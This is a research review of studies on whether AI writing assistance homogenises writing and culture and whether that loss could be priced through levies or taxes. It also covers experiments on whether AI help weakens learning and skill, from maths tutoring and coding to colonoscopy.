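Both groups wrote differently with AI, but the Indians' writing changed more. Indian essays written with AI were 0.22 standard deviations closer to unaided American essays than unaided Indian essays were, while the corresponding shift for Americans was 0.12. A program that guessed a writer's country from emails requesting leave was right 83% of the time when the emails were written without AI and 60% when they were written with it, even though these emails contain few obvious cultural references. The Indians' vocabulary became more varied, which brought it closer to the Americans', so the vocabulary of each text can become richer while the groups become more alike.

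The AI's first food suggestion was always pizza or sushi. Three Indian participants chose sushi with AI and none did without it, but these numbers are too small to show much about tastes. The statistical tests also overstate the certainty of the results, because the main one treats 6,960 pairs of essays as independent observations when all of them come from 118 people.

Other experiments have AI models edit finished texts. Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025), in *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, took 1,000 Reddit stories and 1,000 computer science abstracts from before ChatGPT and had three models polish them. The complexity of the writing usually became more uniform, with its variance falling by 21% to 50%, but the variance rose when one model corrected the grammar of the abstracts. All three models are now well out of date.

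Sourati and colleagues found that the rewritten texts kept nearly all of their meaning, as measured by embeddings. Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, give reasons to doubt this. They used 86 student essays written in 2021 about self-driving cars, each with an expert's feedback. The students made small changes in many directions when they revised their essays. Three AI models revised the same drafts with the same feedback and made larger changes, mostly in one shared direction, even when told only to fix the grammar. One student had written that the perks of self-driving cars did not outweigh the cons. After a grammar edit by AI, the essay said the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits. An embedding can easily miss a reversal like that, because the two sentences share most of their words.

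Abdulhai and colleagues also ran a trial in which 100 people wrote about whether money leads to happiness. Heavy use of AI was associated with almost 70% more essays that took no side. This is weaker evidence of converging viewpoints than it seems, because the trial randomized only access to the AI. The 55 people with access chose how much to use it, and just 27 used it heavily. People without a firm opinion may have been more willing to let the model write.

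Editing can also increase some kinds of variety. In *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?*, Inoshita, Omura and colleagues (2026) had a model rewrite 1,375 student essays under three different instructions. Variation in how the essays linked their sentences and paragraphs fell by 70% to 78%, but the range of perspectives grew. More uniform linking might mean that fewer essays were hard to follow. An AI model scored the essays, though, and its scores for AI-written prose may differ from a human reader's.

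### Writing on real platforms

The best evidence from outside the laboratory comes from the petition site Change.org, which added a tool that drafts a petition from a short description. In late 2023, the United States, Britain and Canada got full access to the tool eleven weeks before Australia did. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (Corpus, Gilbert and colleagues, 2025) uses 1.5 million petitions to compare how writing changed in those three countries with how it changed in Australia. This comparison should cancel out anything that affected all four countries equally, such as the spread of ChatGPT.

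Access to the AI writing tool raised the average similarity between petitions by 0.056, or 23%, but vocabulary became more varied within each petition. Independent raters thought the writing was better, but the petitions were no more likely to attract signatures or comments. Everyone used the same model with the same hidden instructions, so the effect may be larger than it would be for people who use general chatbots in their own ways.

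The petitions also became 49% longer, which makes the similarity figure less certain. Liu and Shu show that some embedding models give longer texts higher similarity scores whatever the texts are about. They measured the similarity among 20,000 Reddit comments twice, first using only the first 10 words of each comment and then the first 150. With one widely used model, average similarity rose from 0.904 to 0.968.

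That increase is eight times the size of an effect that Liu had earlier reported as homogenisation among conservatives on Reddit after ChatGPT's release. Liu and Shu tested the earlier result by replacing every comment with a random one of about the same length, and the replacements reproduced 81% of the difference between conservatives and liberals. After correcting for length, they found no shift towards uniformity in either group. A change in length also accounted for the apparent rise in similarity after ChatGPT's release among answers on two large technical sites in Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites.

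Liu and Shu examined 31 studies and found the greatest risk of this problem in those that compare different periods or use embedding models never trained to judge similarity. Randomised experiments such as Doshi and Hauser's are safer. Agarwal and colleagues' essays were also of similar length with and without AI. The petition study is among those at risk, so its 23% may be too high, but this doesn't mean there is no effect. One common correction can also distort results. When Liu and Shu applied it to Doshi and Hauser's stories, the AI-assisted stories appeared more varied than the others.

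Sourati and colleagues avoid this problem when they track changes over time, because they measure variation in the complexity of writing instead of similarity between embeddings. Their study covers about 880,000 texts, mostly Reddit stories, local news articles and computer science abstracts published between 2018 and 2024. Variation fell in all three after ChatGPT's release, but it was already falling in the abstracts. AI use predicted later falls on Reddit and in the abstracts but not in the news. The Reddit result depends on a statistical model that looks back 20 months, but the data cover only 24 months after the release. Something other than AI could explain part of these trends.

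The evidence from research papers is mixed. According to *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?* (2026), abstracts now carry weaker traces of their writers' native languages than they did before chatbots. Having one model rewrite every abstract weakened the traces further, but this shows the most that AI rewriting could weaken them, since not all researchers use AI and those who do rarely let it rewrite everything.

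Kosch, Hedderich and colleagues (2026), in *How Did Writing Change At CHI?*, analysed the full text of 14,262 papers from a leading conference on how people use computers, from 1982 to 2026. Vocabulary became more varied, and sentence rhythm did not become more uniform. Papers began to share more phrases in 2021, before ChatGPT, but shared phrasing had returned to its historical level by 2026. Words typical of AI, such as "delve", spiked around 2024 and then faded. Authors may have learned to avoid them, or newer models may use them less. The study covers only one field, and its papers are peer-reviewed, but it shows that a rise in similarity can reverse within a few years.

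### Whether prompts or model design restore variety

Jiang and colleagues tried a method of choosing words meant to make answers more varied, but most of the repetition remained. They concluded that developers should also change how they train models, so that variety doesn't depend on users finding the right settings. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that this method had never been shown to increase variety, so its failure is weak evidence about whether cheaper remedies would work.

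They tested five ways of rewording a request for a metaphor, on 12 topics and 15 models. One told the model that it was a poet known for startling imagery, and another told it to avoid whatever most models would say. All five made the answers more varied by most measures based on embeddings. With the most effective wordings, the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% of the answers that could be classified. But the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be chance, and many more answers could not be classified. Rewording a request makes a model repeat its most common idea less often, but it may not produce many new ones.

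In Inoshita and colleagues' essays, the instruction also had an effect, with specific instructions making the depth of argument more varied and vaguer ones making it more uniform. Few people are likely to write specific instructions if an ordinary request already gets them a good answer, since the loss of variety shows up only across the whole group. A company could add such instructions automatically, but if everyone gets the same ones, their answers might become similar in a new way.

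Changing the AI model is another option. Peter and colleagues asked 29 models for climate solutions and found that a model specialised in climate questions helped preserve a broader range of perspectives. In a mathematical model by Thejaswi and colleagues, an AI that adapts to each user can preserve differences between writers. Such an AI would do less for a writer who wants ideas she would not have thought of herself.

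### From similar texts to a less varied culture

The evidence that AI makes writing more alike is strongest for short pieces on a set topic by people who accept an AI's suggestions as they write. The experiments last a single sitting, and the petition study covers eleven weeks. For writing in general, the evidence is mixed, goes back only to late 2022, and mostly concerns style in English. There is even less evidence that people's viewpoints are converging.

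Readers can have more choice even when stories become more similar on average. If 100 people write stories with 50 different plots, and AI then helps 1,000 people write stories with 100 different plots, the average story has more near-duplicates but readers have twice as many plots. On Change.org the number of people taking part did not change, so more petitions did not make up for the greater similarity, though more contributions might do so on other platforms.

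A lasting change in culture would also have to show up when people are not using AI. The closest evidence is a study by Yakura and colleagues, which Kosch and colleagues describe. It found that after ChatGPT's release, words typical of it became more common in unscripted academic conversation on podcasts. But people can pick up a word without changing what they think, and fashions in words often pass, as "delve" seems to be doing.

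## Whether a loss of cultural diversity can be priced

Suppose AI makes culture less varied, and the change lasts. People who use a chatbot would still get better texts, while the loss would be spread across everyone else, which makes variety a public good in this respect. For example, if one more story about a lighthouse keeper costs each of a million readers a thousandth of a cent in lost variety, the total cost is $10. A writer who gains $5 by accepting the chatbot's plot will still accept it, because her own share of the cost is a thousandth of a cent.

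The losers include readers, later writers and small cultures whose habits of expression appear less often in print. They have no part in the sale of the AI service, and nobody else gains what they lose, so their loss meets the first two conditions. Some related losses don't meet both. A writer who accepts a blander sentence than she would have written has chosen to do so, and an illustrator who loses work to AI suffers mainly a pecuniary effect, since customers get their pictures for less.

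It is less clear how large the loss is, whether those who cause it already bear some of it, and whether a charge would reduce it. The answers depend largely on why people's work becomes more alike, and the reason differs between mathematical models of AI use.

### Users who settle for the default

Castro, Gao and Martin (2023), in *Human-AI Interactions and Societal Pitfalls*, model users who know what they want but find it tiresome to explain. The AI has learned how preferences vary across the population. A user can describe her own preference, and the more precisely she does so, the more weight *k* the AI gives to her description rather than to the population average. If her preference lies *d* standard deviations from the average, her expected loss is

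L = (1 − k)²d² + k(1 − k) − (λ/2) ln(1 − k).

The first term is the pull towards the average, the second is the risk of misunderstanding, and the third is the effort of explaining, which λ converts into the same units. She can also do the task herself, perfectly, at a fixed cost Γ.

Say journalists want their articles to be 800 words long on average, with a standard deviation of 100. If λ is 1 and Γ is 1.2, the formula gives:

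| Preferred length | What the journalist does | Average result | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 850 words | Accepts the default | 800 words | 0.25 |
| 880 words | Accepts the default | 800 words | 0.64 |
| 900 words | Gives some instructions | 850 words | 0.85 |
| 1,000 words | Gives detailed instructions | 957 words | 1.12 |
| 1,100 words | Writes it herself | 1,100 words | 1.20 |

The journalist who wants 880 words ends up furthest from her preference. Castro and colleagues prove that this generally happens to people whose tastes are unusual, but not quite unusual enough to be worth explaining to the AI. They also prove that when everyone uses the AI, the results vary less than people's preferences do.

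AI leaves none of these journalists worse off, because each could still write without it. The model also does not include readers, so it explains why the journalists' work converges but has no external cost in it.

An external cost appears once the articles train the next AI. The range of articles the AI treats as normal narrows, and people with unusual tastes have to explain more to get what they want. If everyone has to use the AI and no preference lies beyond some limit, all output eventually becomes identical. Retraining did not have this effect in the model by Thejaswi and colleagues, where the pressure to conform was fixed. In the model by Castro and colleagues, users resist less as resisting gets harder. If people can opt out of using the AI, those with the most unusual tastes go back to writing without it, and their work makes the next AI's output more varied. The model pessimistically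 assumes that each AI learns only from the previous round's output. Castro and colleagues cite earlier research in which keeping the original human data in the training set prevented collapse.

The loss of diversity harms later users with uncommon tastes. Castro and colleagues recommend making preferences easier to communicate, helping people keep the ability to work without AI, and training on distinctive writing, but they do not suggest a charge. In their simulations, adding work by the most unusual 1% of people to each round of training preserved 57% of the original variance, compared with 5% when the added work came from the most typical 50%.

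A charge per token could even make the loss of variety worse, because it makes long instructions more expensive. If λ doubles in the example, the journalist who wants 900 words accepts 800 instead, which reduces variety, while the one who wants 1,000 writes the article herself, which increases it. A realistic charge would be tiny compared with the value of a journalist's time, but it would encourage both responses.

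### Producers who gain by being different

People who sell their work have a reason not to sound like their competitors. Raghavan (2024), in *Competition and Diversity in Generative AI*, models producers who use the same AI and earn less when they make the same kind of thing. The producers can make the AI's output more or less varied, but they can't change which kinds of output it ranks highest.

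In his simplest example, two producers choose between a popular kind of story, worth $3, and a less popular one, worth $2. If both produce the same kind, they split its value. A producer with no competitor would always choose the popular kind. With two, each chooses it four times in five, because at that rate both kinds earn an average of $1.80. But the total value would be highest if each chose it three times in five:

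| How often each produces the popular kind | Average value to society |
|---|---|
| Always | $3.00 |
| 4 times in 5 (competition) | $3.60 |
| 3 times in 5 (best without coordination) | $3.80 |

Competition achieves three quarters of the possible improvement here. The rest is an external cost, which falls on the rival producer and on readers who wanted the less popular story. A 50-cent tax on the popular kind or a 50-cent subsidy for the other kind would correct it. A 50-cent tax on every AI-written story would leave the mix unchanged, because it would make both kinds less profitable by the same amount. A uniform charge per query has the same defect.

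Raghavan proves that more competitors, or a stiffer penalty for similarity, always lead to more variety. The result is still less varied than would be best, but it has at least half the value of the best possible outcome. He also had six small language models play Scattergories, a word game that rewards only answers nobody else gives. The model that was best on its own gave a valid answer 92% of the time, against 68% for another model. But with enough players, the second model did better because it had a wider range of valid answers. This gives competition authorities a reason to keep several different AI models on the market, although Jiang and colleagues found similarities between companies' models that limit how much this would help.

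Raghavan concludes that homogenisation is unlikely to persist in competitive markets. That seems too strong for writing in general. An employee gains nothing by making a request for leave original, and a teacher's homework questions are just as useful if every other teacher sets the same ones. Raghavan also acknowledges that the paper's economic model may leave out losses to consumers and to people whose published work is used to train AI but who aren't paid for its variety.

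### When AI use makes later AI worse

The best theoretical case for a per-use charge comes from a model in which AI use makes AI worse. *Generative artificial intelligence reduces social welfare through model collapse* (Baumann, Akçay and Plotkin, 2026) considers pairs of people who produce something together, such as a joint assignment. Each person can do her share, do nothing or hand her share to AI. Using AI takes less effort than doing the work, but the quality of AI's output falls as more people use it, because later AI models train on that output.

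Suppose a person's own work takes $4 of effort and creates $12 of value, which she splits equally with her partner. Using AI takes $3 of effort, but the value it creates falls in proportion to the share of people who use it, from $12 when almost nobody does to $8 when everyone does. When half of them use it, it creates $10. A user then saves $1 of effort and loses $1 of value, her half of the $2 shortfall, so nobody gains by switching. The average person ends up with $7.50, compared with $8 if AI had never existed.

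Some AI use would still be worthwhile. If *c*ₕ and *c*ₐ are the costs of human and AI work, and *m* measures how fast AI deteriorates with use, the share of people who use it settles at 2(*c*ₕ − *c*ₐ)/*m*. The best share is a quarter of that, (*c*ₕ − *c*ₐ)/(2*m*). In the example, the best share is one person in eight, which raises the average gain to about $8.06. A charge of 75 cents per use would reduce use to that level.

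The cost falls partly on the user's partner and partly on everyone else who uses AI. Partners can often complain or refuse to work together again. If partners held each other fully to account, only one person in four would use AI, people would be as well off as they were without AI, and the right charge would fall to 50 cents.

Baumann and colleagues prove that AI always lowers welfare when people would do a task without AI and some still do it themselves once AI is available. They call such tasks "poetry". AI raises welfare when it does "busy-work", such as transcribing meetings, which people would not do without AI. But people who get used to using AI for busy-work may also start using it for poetry.

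All of this depends on AI getting noticeably worse as people use it. AI models have kept improving since 2022, even as AI-generated text has spread across the internet. Developers can filter their training data, pay for human writing and keep old data, so *m* may be small. If it is small enough, AI raises welfare even for poetry. Baumann and colleagues recommend protecting incentives for human work, and detecting and labelling AI-generated text so that developers can control how much of it they train on. Labels address the damage more precisely than a charge would, because a charge would also apply to private text that no model will train on.

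*Generative AI as a Non-Convex Supply Shock* (2026) derives a tax on each unit of AI-generated content for another reason: a flood of such content makes good work harder to find. The tax should rise as AI content saturates the market and as good work becomes harder to tell from noise. A government would have to measure both, probably separately for novels, songs and product reviews.

### Measuring variety and putting a value on it

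A corrective charge requires a measure of variety and a price for it. The economist Martin Weitzman proposed a measure in *On Diversity* (1992). It starts from the distance between each pair of items and defines the diversity *V* of a set *S* by

V(S) = max over i of [V(S without i) + d(i, S without i)],

where *d* is the distance from item *i* to its nearest neighbour among the rest. Each item therefore adds only what sets it apart from the item most like it.

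A collection might contain two stories about lighthouse keepers that are 1 unit apart, a shipwreck story 4 units from both, and a mermaid story 6 units from all the others. One lighthouse story alone has a diversity of 0. The second adds 1, the shipwreck story adds 4 and the mermaid story adds 6, for a total of 11.

| Change to the set | Diversity |
|---|---|
| None | 11 |
| Remove one lighthouse story | 10 |
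| Remove the shipwreck | 7 |
| Remove the mermaid | 5 |
| Replace the mermaid with a third lighthouse story | 6 |

This function works reasonably well for species, because biologists can measure genetic distance. Linguists can also estimate the distance between languages from their vocabulary and grammar. But the function doesn't account for how common each thing is. A language with one elderly speaker adds as much diversity as it would with a million, and a set of 99 lighthouse stories and one mermaid story counts as almost as diverse as an even mixture of the two. AI seems more likely to make unusual work rarer than to eliminate it, so the function wouldn't measure much of the change.

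Measured differences in style depend on the measuring tool, and Liu and Shu showed that some embeddings respond largely to text length. Differences in viewpoint are even harder to measure. Embeddings can miss that two texts reach opposite conclusions, and an absurd conspiracy theory can count as a large contribution to diversity because it is far from everything else.

Weitzman's function also doesn't produce a value in money. Economists usually estimate the money value of a public good by asking people what they would pay for it. Trine Bille Hansen's *The Willingness-to-Pay for the Royal Theatre in Copenhagen as a Public Good* (1997) found that Danes valued the theatre at no less than its public subsidy, even though many of them never went. If 100 million households would each pay $10 a year to keep writing varied, the total would be $1 billion, or 0.1 cents per query if spread over a trillion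 queries. That is more than 30 times the pollution damage from a typical query.

That figure depends entirely on the $10, which there is little reason to trust. People know what a theatre is, but few know how varied today's writing is or how much variety AI might remove. Survey answers also tend to change little with the size of the loss. In *Measuring Natural Resource Damages with Contingent Valuation* (1993), William Desvousges and colleagues found that people would pay about $80 to save 2,000 birds and $88 to save 200,000. Adding up what people would pay also gives little weight to a small language whose speakers are poor. Many people would pay to see less of the viewpoints they dislike, which would make a loss of political variety look like a benefit. Some critics object to pricing culture at all, but people who accept the idea would still struggle to find a usable number.

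### Quotas, funds and levies

Governments that want to protect culture rarely try to price its loss. Some use quotas. France generally requires radio stations to give 40% of their popular-music airtime to songs in French or a regional language, and European Union rules require at least 30% of video-on-demand catalogues to be European works. Some governments also tax distribution to fund local work. France adds a tax of about 11% to cinema tickets, including those for Hollywood films, and uses the money to support film-making. In 2024 Canada's broadcasting regulator ordered large streaming services to pay 5% of their Canadian revenue towards Canadian content, and several of them challenged the order in court.

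Under UNESCO's 2005 convention on the diversity of cultural expressions, member states have the right to adopt measures like these. The convention recognises that cultural goods have more than commercial value, and it set up an international fund that relies on voluntary contributions. It has no provision for estimating what a loss of diversity is worth.

A levy can also be used as a threat. *Australia to tax Meta if it doesn't pay news publishers* (Tobitt, 2026) reports that Australia's proposed levy on Google and Meta is meant to push them into deals with news publishers.

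Several people and organisations proposed cultural levies on AI in 2026. In March, Arthur Mensch, head of the French AI developer Mistral, called for a levy on the revenue of AI providers in Europe. According to AFP, the money would go to a European fund for new content and the cultural sectors. ITPro's *Mistral CEO calls for AI cultural levy* notes that American and Chinese providers would pay too. Tech.eu's *AI model giants should pay a levy to operate in Europe* (2026) mentions a rate of 1% to 5%, which Mistral did not confirm. European Business Magazine's *Mistral Wants to Pay Europe for Its Content* puts it at around 1% to 1.5%. In return, developers could legally train on anything freely accessible online, which may be worth more to Mistral than the levy would cost.

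Open Future's *Sharing the Value of AI training* (2026) develops the idea further by proposing that AI companies pay a percentage of their EU revenue from selling access to models trained on publicly available content. Creators could no longer opt out of training except by putting their work behind a paywall or similar barrier. Most of the money would go to creators and rights holders, with a guaranteed share for authors and performers. A fixed share would go to libraries, archives, museums, open knowledge projects and public media. The paper does not specify the size of the shares.

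The German government's proposal of November 2026 comes closer to a charge on use. Cornelißen (2026), in *Bundesregierung will Vergütung für KI-Output*, reports that providers would pay when their systems generate content that competes with human work, even if no particular work is recognisable in it. Collecting societies, which gather royalties for authors and musicians, would pass the money to rights holders who let providers train on their work for free. It is unclear whether computer code would count as competing content. The government also warns that new rules could make AI models more expensive.

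None of these proposals for AI has become law, and no government seems to have adopted a levy on AI services to protect cultural variety. The European Commission has a legislative package planned for the second quarter of 2027 that touches on copyright. In the United States, *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) lists taxes on AI revenue and on tokens. The aims in its summary include fair contributions, fewer layoffs and checks on corporate power, but not cultural variety.

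The European proposals mainly aim to pay people whose work AI companies use or compete with. That may be fair, but it doesn't put a price on homogenisation, because a company whose model gave varied answers would pay the same percentage as one whose model always gave the same answer.

### Charging for AI use or paying for variety

A per-use charge makes sense if AI use itself does the damage, as in the model by Baumann and colleagues. It would also raise more money as AI use grows. Faivre and Cen point out that a tax can help with a harm through how the government spends the revenue, even if the tax doesn't price the harm. For each €10 billion of AI revenue in Europe, a 1% tax would raise €100 million and a 5% tax would raise €500 million.

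The charge is poorly targeted as a way to change behaviour, though, because it applies equally to dull and original work, and to a meeting transcript and a novel. The government could instead charge AI companies according to how similar their models' answers are, but a company could cut its bill by having its model add random details. Such a rule would need a much better measure of variety than anyone has now.

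Paying directly for variety avoids some of these problems. A funder can give a grant to an unusual novel or a newspaper in a small language without estimating the harm from a query. Pigou's reasoning also supports subsidising people who add to a public good. In Raghavan's example, a subsidy for the less popular story works where a uniform tax fails.

Committees that award funds may prefer safe projects, and a government that pays for viewpoints may favour its own. Money distributed according to sales or airplay goes mostly to work that is already popular. Money paid through publishers and record labels may not reach writers at all. Rijo (2026) reports in *AI licensing fees may bypass creators, University of Amsterdam paper argues* that the paper raises this problem about AI licence fees.

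On balance, the case for funding variety is stronger than the case for pricing its loss, and the money need not come from AI companies. If it comes from a levy on them, the levy should be judged as a way to raise revenue, since there is little reason to expect it to make writing more varied. Part of the money could buy new work from people with unusual tastes. Castro and colleagues' simulations suggest that this would do the most to keep later AI models varied. AI companies have a commercial reason to buy some of this work, but they will probably buy too little if their competitors can train on it once it is published.

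## Whether AI use weakens human skill

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described a problem in automated industrial plants. The machine does the routine work, and a human operator takes over when something goes wrong. But operators who rarely run the plant by hand get out of practice, so they are poorly prepared to take over, which is the hardest part of their job. She added that the operators of her day had learned by running plants manually, and that later operators would not have that experience.

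Deskilling includes both losing a skill, as when an experienced doctor can no longer spot a tumour unaided, and never acquiring it, as may happen to a trainee who always had AI help. Practice might restore the doctor's skill fairly quickly, but the trainee has to start from the beginning. People also drop skills they no longer need, as many drivers did with map reading. That does little harm unless they have to work without the machine, check its results or learn something that builds on the old skill. For example, a pupil who uses a calculator to add fractions and never learns how to add them will struggle with algebra.

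Most experiments test whether people learn less with AI, because an hour of learning is far easier to study than the slow loss of an existing skill.

### Practising with the answers at hand

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial run at a large Turkish high school in autumn 2023. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, nearly 1,000 students in about 50 classrooms had four 90-minute maths sessions, in which some practised alone, some with ChatGPT, and some with a version that gave hints but withheld answers.

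Students with ordinary ChatGPT solved 48% more practice problems than those who worked alone, but scored 17% worse on a later test, according to KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests*. At that rate, a class that would have averaged 60 points would get about 50. Students whose version gave hints solved 127% more practice problems, and their test scores matched those of students who had worked alone, so the hints seem to have prevented the harm but didn't improve learning.

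Knowledge at Wharton reports that students who used AI also overestimated how much they had learned. This supports treating some skill loss as an internality, since people can't take into account a loss they don't notice. But the trial covered a few sessions at one school and used a chatbot that is now long out of date.

Experienced workers can also learn less when AI does the work. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, asked 52 programmers to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library that none of them had used. Half could consult an AI assistant able to write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. The AI group averaged 50%, about 15 percentage points lower than the others (4.15 points out of 27, which Shen and Tamkin give as 17%). The gap was widest on questions about finding errors, the skill people need to check an AI's code.

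The AI group wasn't significantly faster, although all 26 of its members finished both tasks in the 35 minutes allowed, while four of the other 26 did not. Some people spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant. Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users by how they had worked:

| Use of the assistant | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
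| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Had it find and fix errors repeatedly | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Asked for code with explanations | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked about the code | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |

The 12 people in the last three rows averaged 69%, at least as high as the group without AI. Asking for explanations may have protected their learning, but these groups are tiny and people chose their own approach. Someone curious enough to ask how the code works might have done well on the quiz anyway.

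### Giving up sooner

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, tested whether people also become less willing to try. They recruited 1,222 Americans online for three experiments. One group solved problems with GPT-5 in a sidebar, which would give answers on request. After about 10 minutes, the sidebar disappeared without warning, and everyone was given three more problems to solve alone, any of which they could skip.

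| Experiment | People analysed | Solved: AI group / others | Skipped: AI group / others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% / 74% | 20% / 11% |
| Fractions, improved design | 585 | 71% / 77% | 10% / 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% / 89% | 8% / 1% |

The first experiment exaggerates the effect. Liu and colleagues excluded people who had solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but weak participants in the AI group could reach three by asking the AI. The analysis kept 120 of the 163 people without AI and 185 of the 191 with it. In the second experiment, the researchers used a short test, given before anyone had AI, to decide whom to include, and the gap in problems solved shrank from 17 percentage points to 6. The difference in how often people skipped problems could have been due to chance in that experiment, though it was clearer in the reading experiment.

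After the second experiment, 61% of the AI group said they had mainly used the AI to get answers. They solved 65% of the final problems. Those who had asked for hints or clarifications solved 76%, about the same as the comparison group, who never had AI. The 12% who said they had ignored the AI solved 89%. They had worked unaided, like the comparison group, so their higher score suggests that more able or more determined people were more likely to ignore the AI. The same differences in ability or determination could explain part of the gap between people who asked for hints and people who asked for answers.

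Fifteen minutes is too short a time to forget how to add fractions, so the AI group had probably missed some practice and got used to quick answers. Liu and colleagues tested people immediately, so they don't know whether the effect lasts even a few hours. Participants' pay didn't depend on correct answers, so they lost no money by giving up. People with an exam or a job at stake might persist longer.

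Secret AI use is another problem for online experiments like this. In two of Shen and Tamkin's pilot studies, 35% and 25% of participants used AI after being told not to, so the main study used screen recordings to detect it. Liu and colleagues asked people not to use AI when the sidebar was absent, and anyone who ignored them would have made the comparison less reliable.

### Raising the price of help

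If easy access to AI weakens learning, a higher price might protect it. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026) tested this with 124 American graduates who solved logic puzzles for about an hour. Each puzzle gave five clues to the order of six objects. Participants worked alone for about 8 minutes, then for 20 minutes under one of three randomly assigned conditions, and then alone again.

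One group had no AI in the middle phase. The other two could click a button to learn the position of one randomly chosen object. A solved puzzle earned one point, worth 15 cents, and each click cost either 0.1 or 0.18 points. Five clicks could solve a puzzle, because only one position would be left for the sixth object. Someone who did this would keep 0.5 points at the lower price and 0.1 points at the higher one.

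| | No AI | Higher price | Lower price |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 42 | 39 | 43 |
| Cost of a request | – | 2.7 cents | 1.5 cents |
| Average number of requests | – | 3.33 | 6.67 |
| Gain in correct objects per minute, first phase to last | 1.95 | 1.66 | 1.32 |
| Time per puzzle in the last phase | 92 seconds | 87 seconds | 112 seconds |

Everyone improved with practice, but people with cheap help improved least. The evidence for this is weak. The difference in requests between the two prices and the difference in gains between cheap help and no AI are statistically significant only in a one-sided test at the 10% level. If there were no real effect, chance alone would produce a difference this large in the expected direction up to one time in ten. The usual two-sided test would give probabilities of roughly 14% and 20%, which most researchers would call inconclusive.

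In the last phase, the groups did not differ in how many objects they got right, but people who had previously had cheap AI help took about 20 seconds longer per puzzle than people who never had AI. A difference that large would arise by chance only about one time in a hundred.

Wu and colleagues then looked at how people had used the help. They combined accuracy and speed into an estimate of each person's underlying ability before and after the middle phase, and modelled the change as

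change in ability = *a* + *b* × starting ability + *c* × solo share.

The solo share is the average fraction of time on a puzzle that a person spent working before first asking for help. A person who thinks for 80 seconds, asks for help three times and finishes 20 seconds later has a solo share of 80%. Another who immediately asks three times has a solo share close to zero, although both made the same number of requests.

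People with a higher solo share gained more (*c* = 0.125, 95% interval 0.002 to 0.246). One more minute of independent work in the 20-minute phase was associated with about 1.5% better accuracy and 2.5% faster solving afterwards. When Wu and colleagues replaced the solo share with the number of requests, they found no link to gains (estimate 0.0004, interval −0.12 to 0.12).

This doesn't prove that effort caused the learning, because nobody assigned solo shares at random. People without AI also have a solo share of 100% by definition, so the measure partly reflects which group someone was in. Once the model includes the price groups, the interval for *c* runs from −0.017 to 0.245 and no longer excludes zero. The simulated "AI" was more like an answer key than a chatbot, because it always gave a correct position and never explained anything.

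Even so, this is unusually direct evidence on how a charge might affect skill. An 80% higher price was associated with half as many requests, but a request costs the same whether someone thinks first or clicks immediately. The difference between the two prices, 1.2 cents a request, is about 400 times the estimated pollution damage from a typical query, so a charge that covered only pollution would hardly change how people learn. Wu and colleagues recommend designs that ask users for a first attempt, delay help or give partial hints.

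### When AI helps people learn

AI tutors can do better than the one in Turkey. Gregory Kestin and colleagues (2025), in *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning*, had 194 physics students at Harvard take one lesson with an AI tutor at home and another in a well-taught class. Students learned about twice as much from the tutor, and usually in less time. The researchers had carefully designed the tutor to take students through one step at a time. They tested only two lessons and did not check what students remembered months later.

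Martín De Simone and colleagues (2025) evaluated a six-week after-school programme in Nigeria in which pupils worked with a chatbot under a teacher's guidance. Their paper, *From Chalkboards to Chatbots*, reports that test scores rose by about 0.3 standard deviations. The comparison group got no extra lessons, so some of the gain may come from the added teaching time.

Older tools also give some reason for optimism. Reviews of 79 and 54 classroom studies found that calculators improved pupils' mathematical skills, as Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) note in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*. But a pupil with a calculator still has to decide what to calculate, whereas a chatbot can do the whole problem. Margondai and colleagues consider this a plausible but unproven reason why AI might be worse for skill.

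Across the experiments, people who take finished answers from AI tend to learn less. Those who use it for hints or explanations mostly do as well as people without it, and a good tutor can help them do better. The Turkish trial is especially useful because it assigned the two kinds of chatbot at random, so differences between the people who would choose each kind can't explain why only one did harm.

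### Lasting loss in working adults

The best-known evidence that AI weakens a skill people already have comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021 to highlight possible growths on the screen. Doctors then did some examinations with AI and others without it.

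Zhou (2025) summarises the results in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations in the three months before AI was introduced, and in 22.4% of the 648 examinations they did without AI in the three months after. The 95% confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. The 19 doctors had an average of 28 years' experience.

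Critics object that the study didn't randomly assign doctors to be exposed to AI or not, and that the patients before and after the change differed. The later group had more men, who are more likely to have adenomas. That should have raised detection, so it probably doesn't explain the fall, but other differences may have gone unnoticed. Critics also note that the study didn't report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, and hurried examinations find fewer growths.

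Margondai and colleagues add that two other measures did not fall significantly, which they find hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill. The average number of adenomas per examination is weak evidence against a loss, because it fell from 0.54 to 0.43, a proportional drop about as large as the main result, and the change narrowly missed statistical significance. The other measure is more reassuring, because doctors found as many advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, as before.

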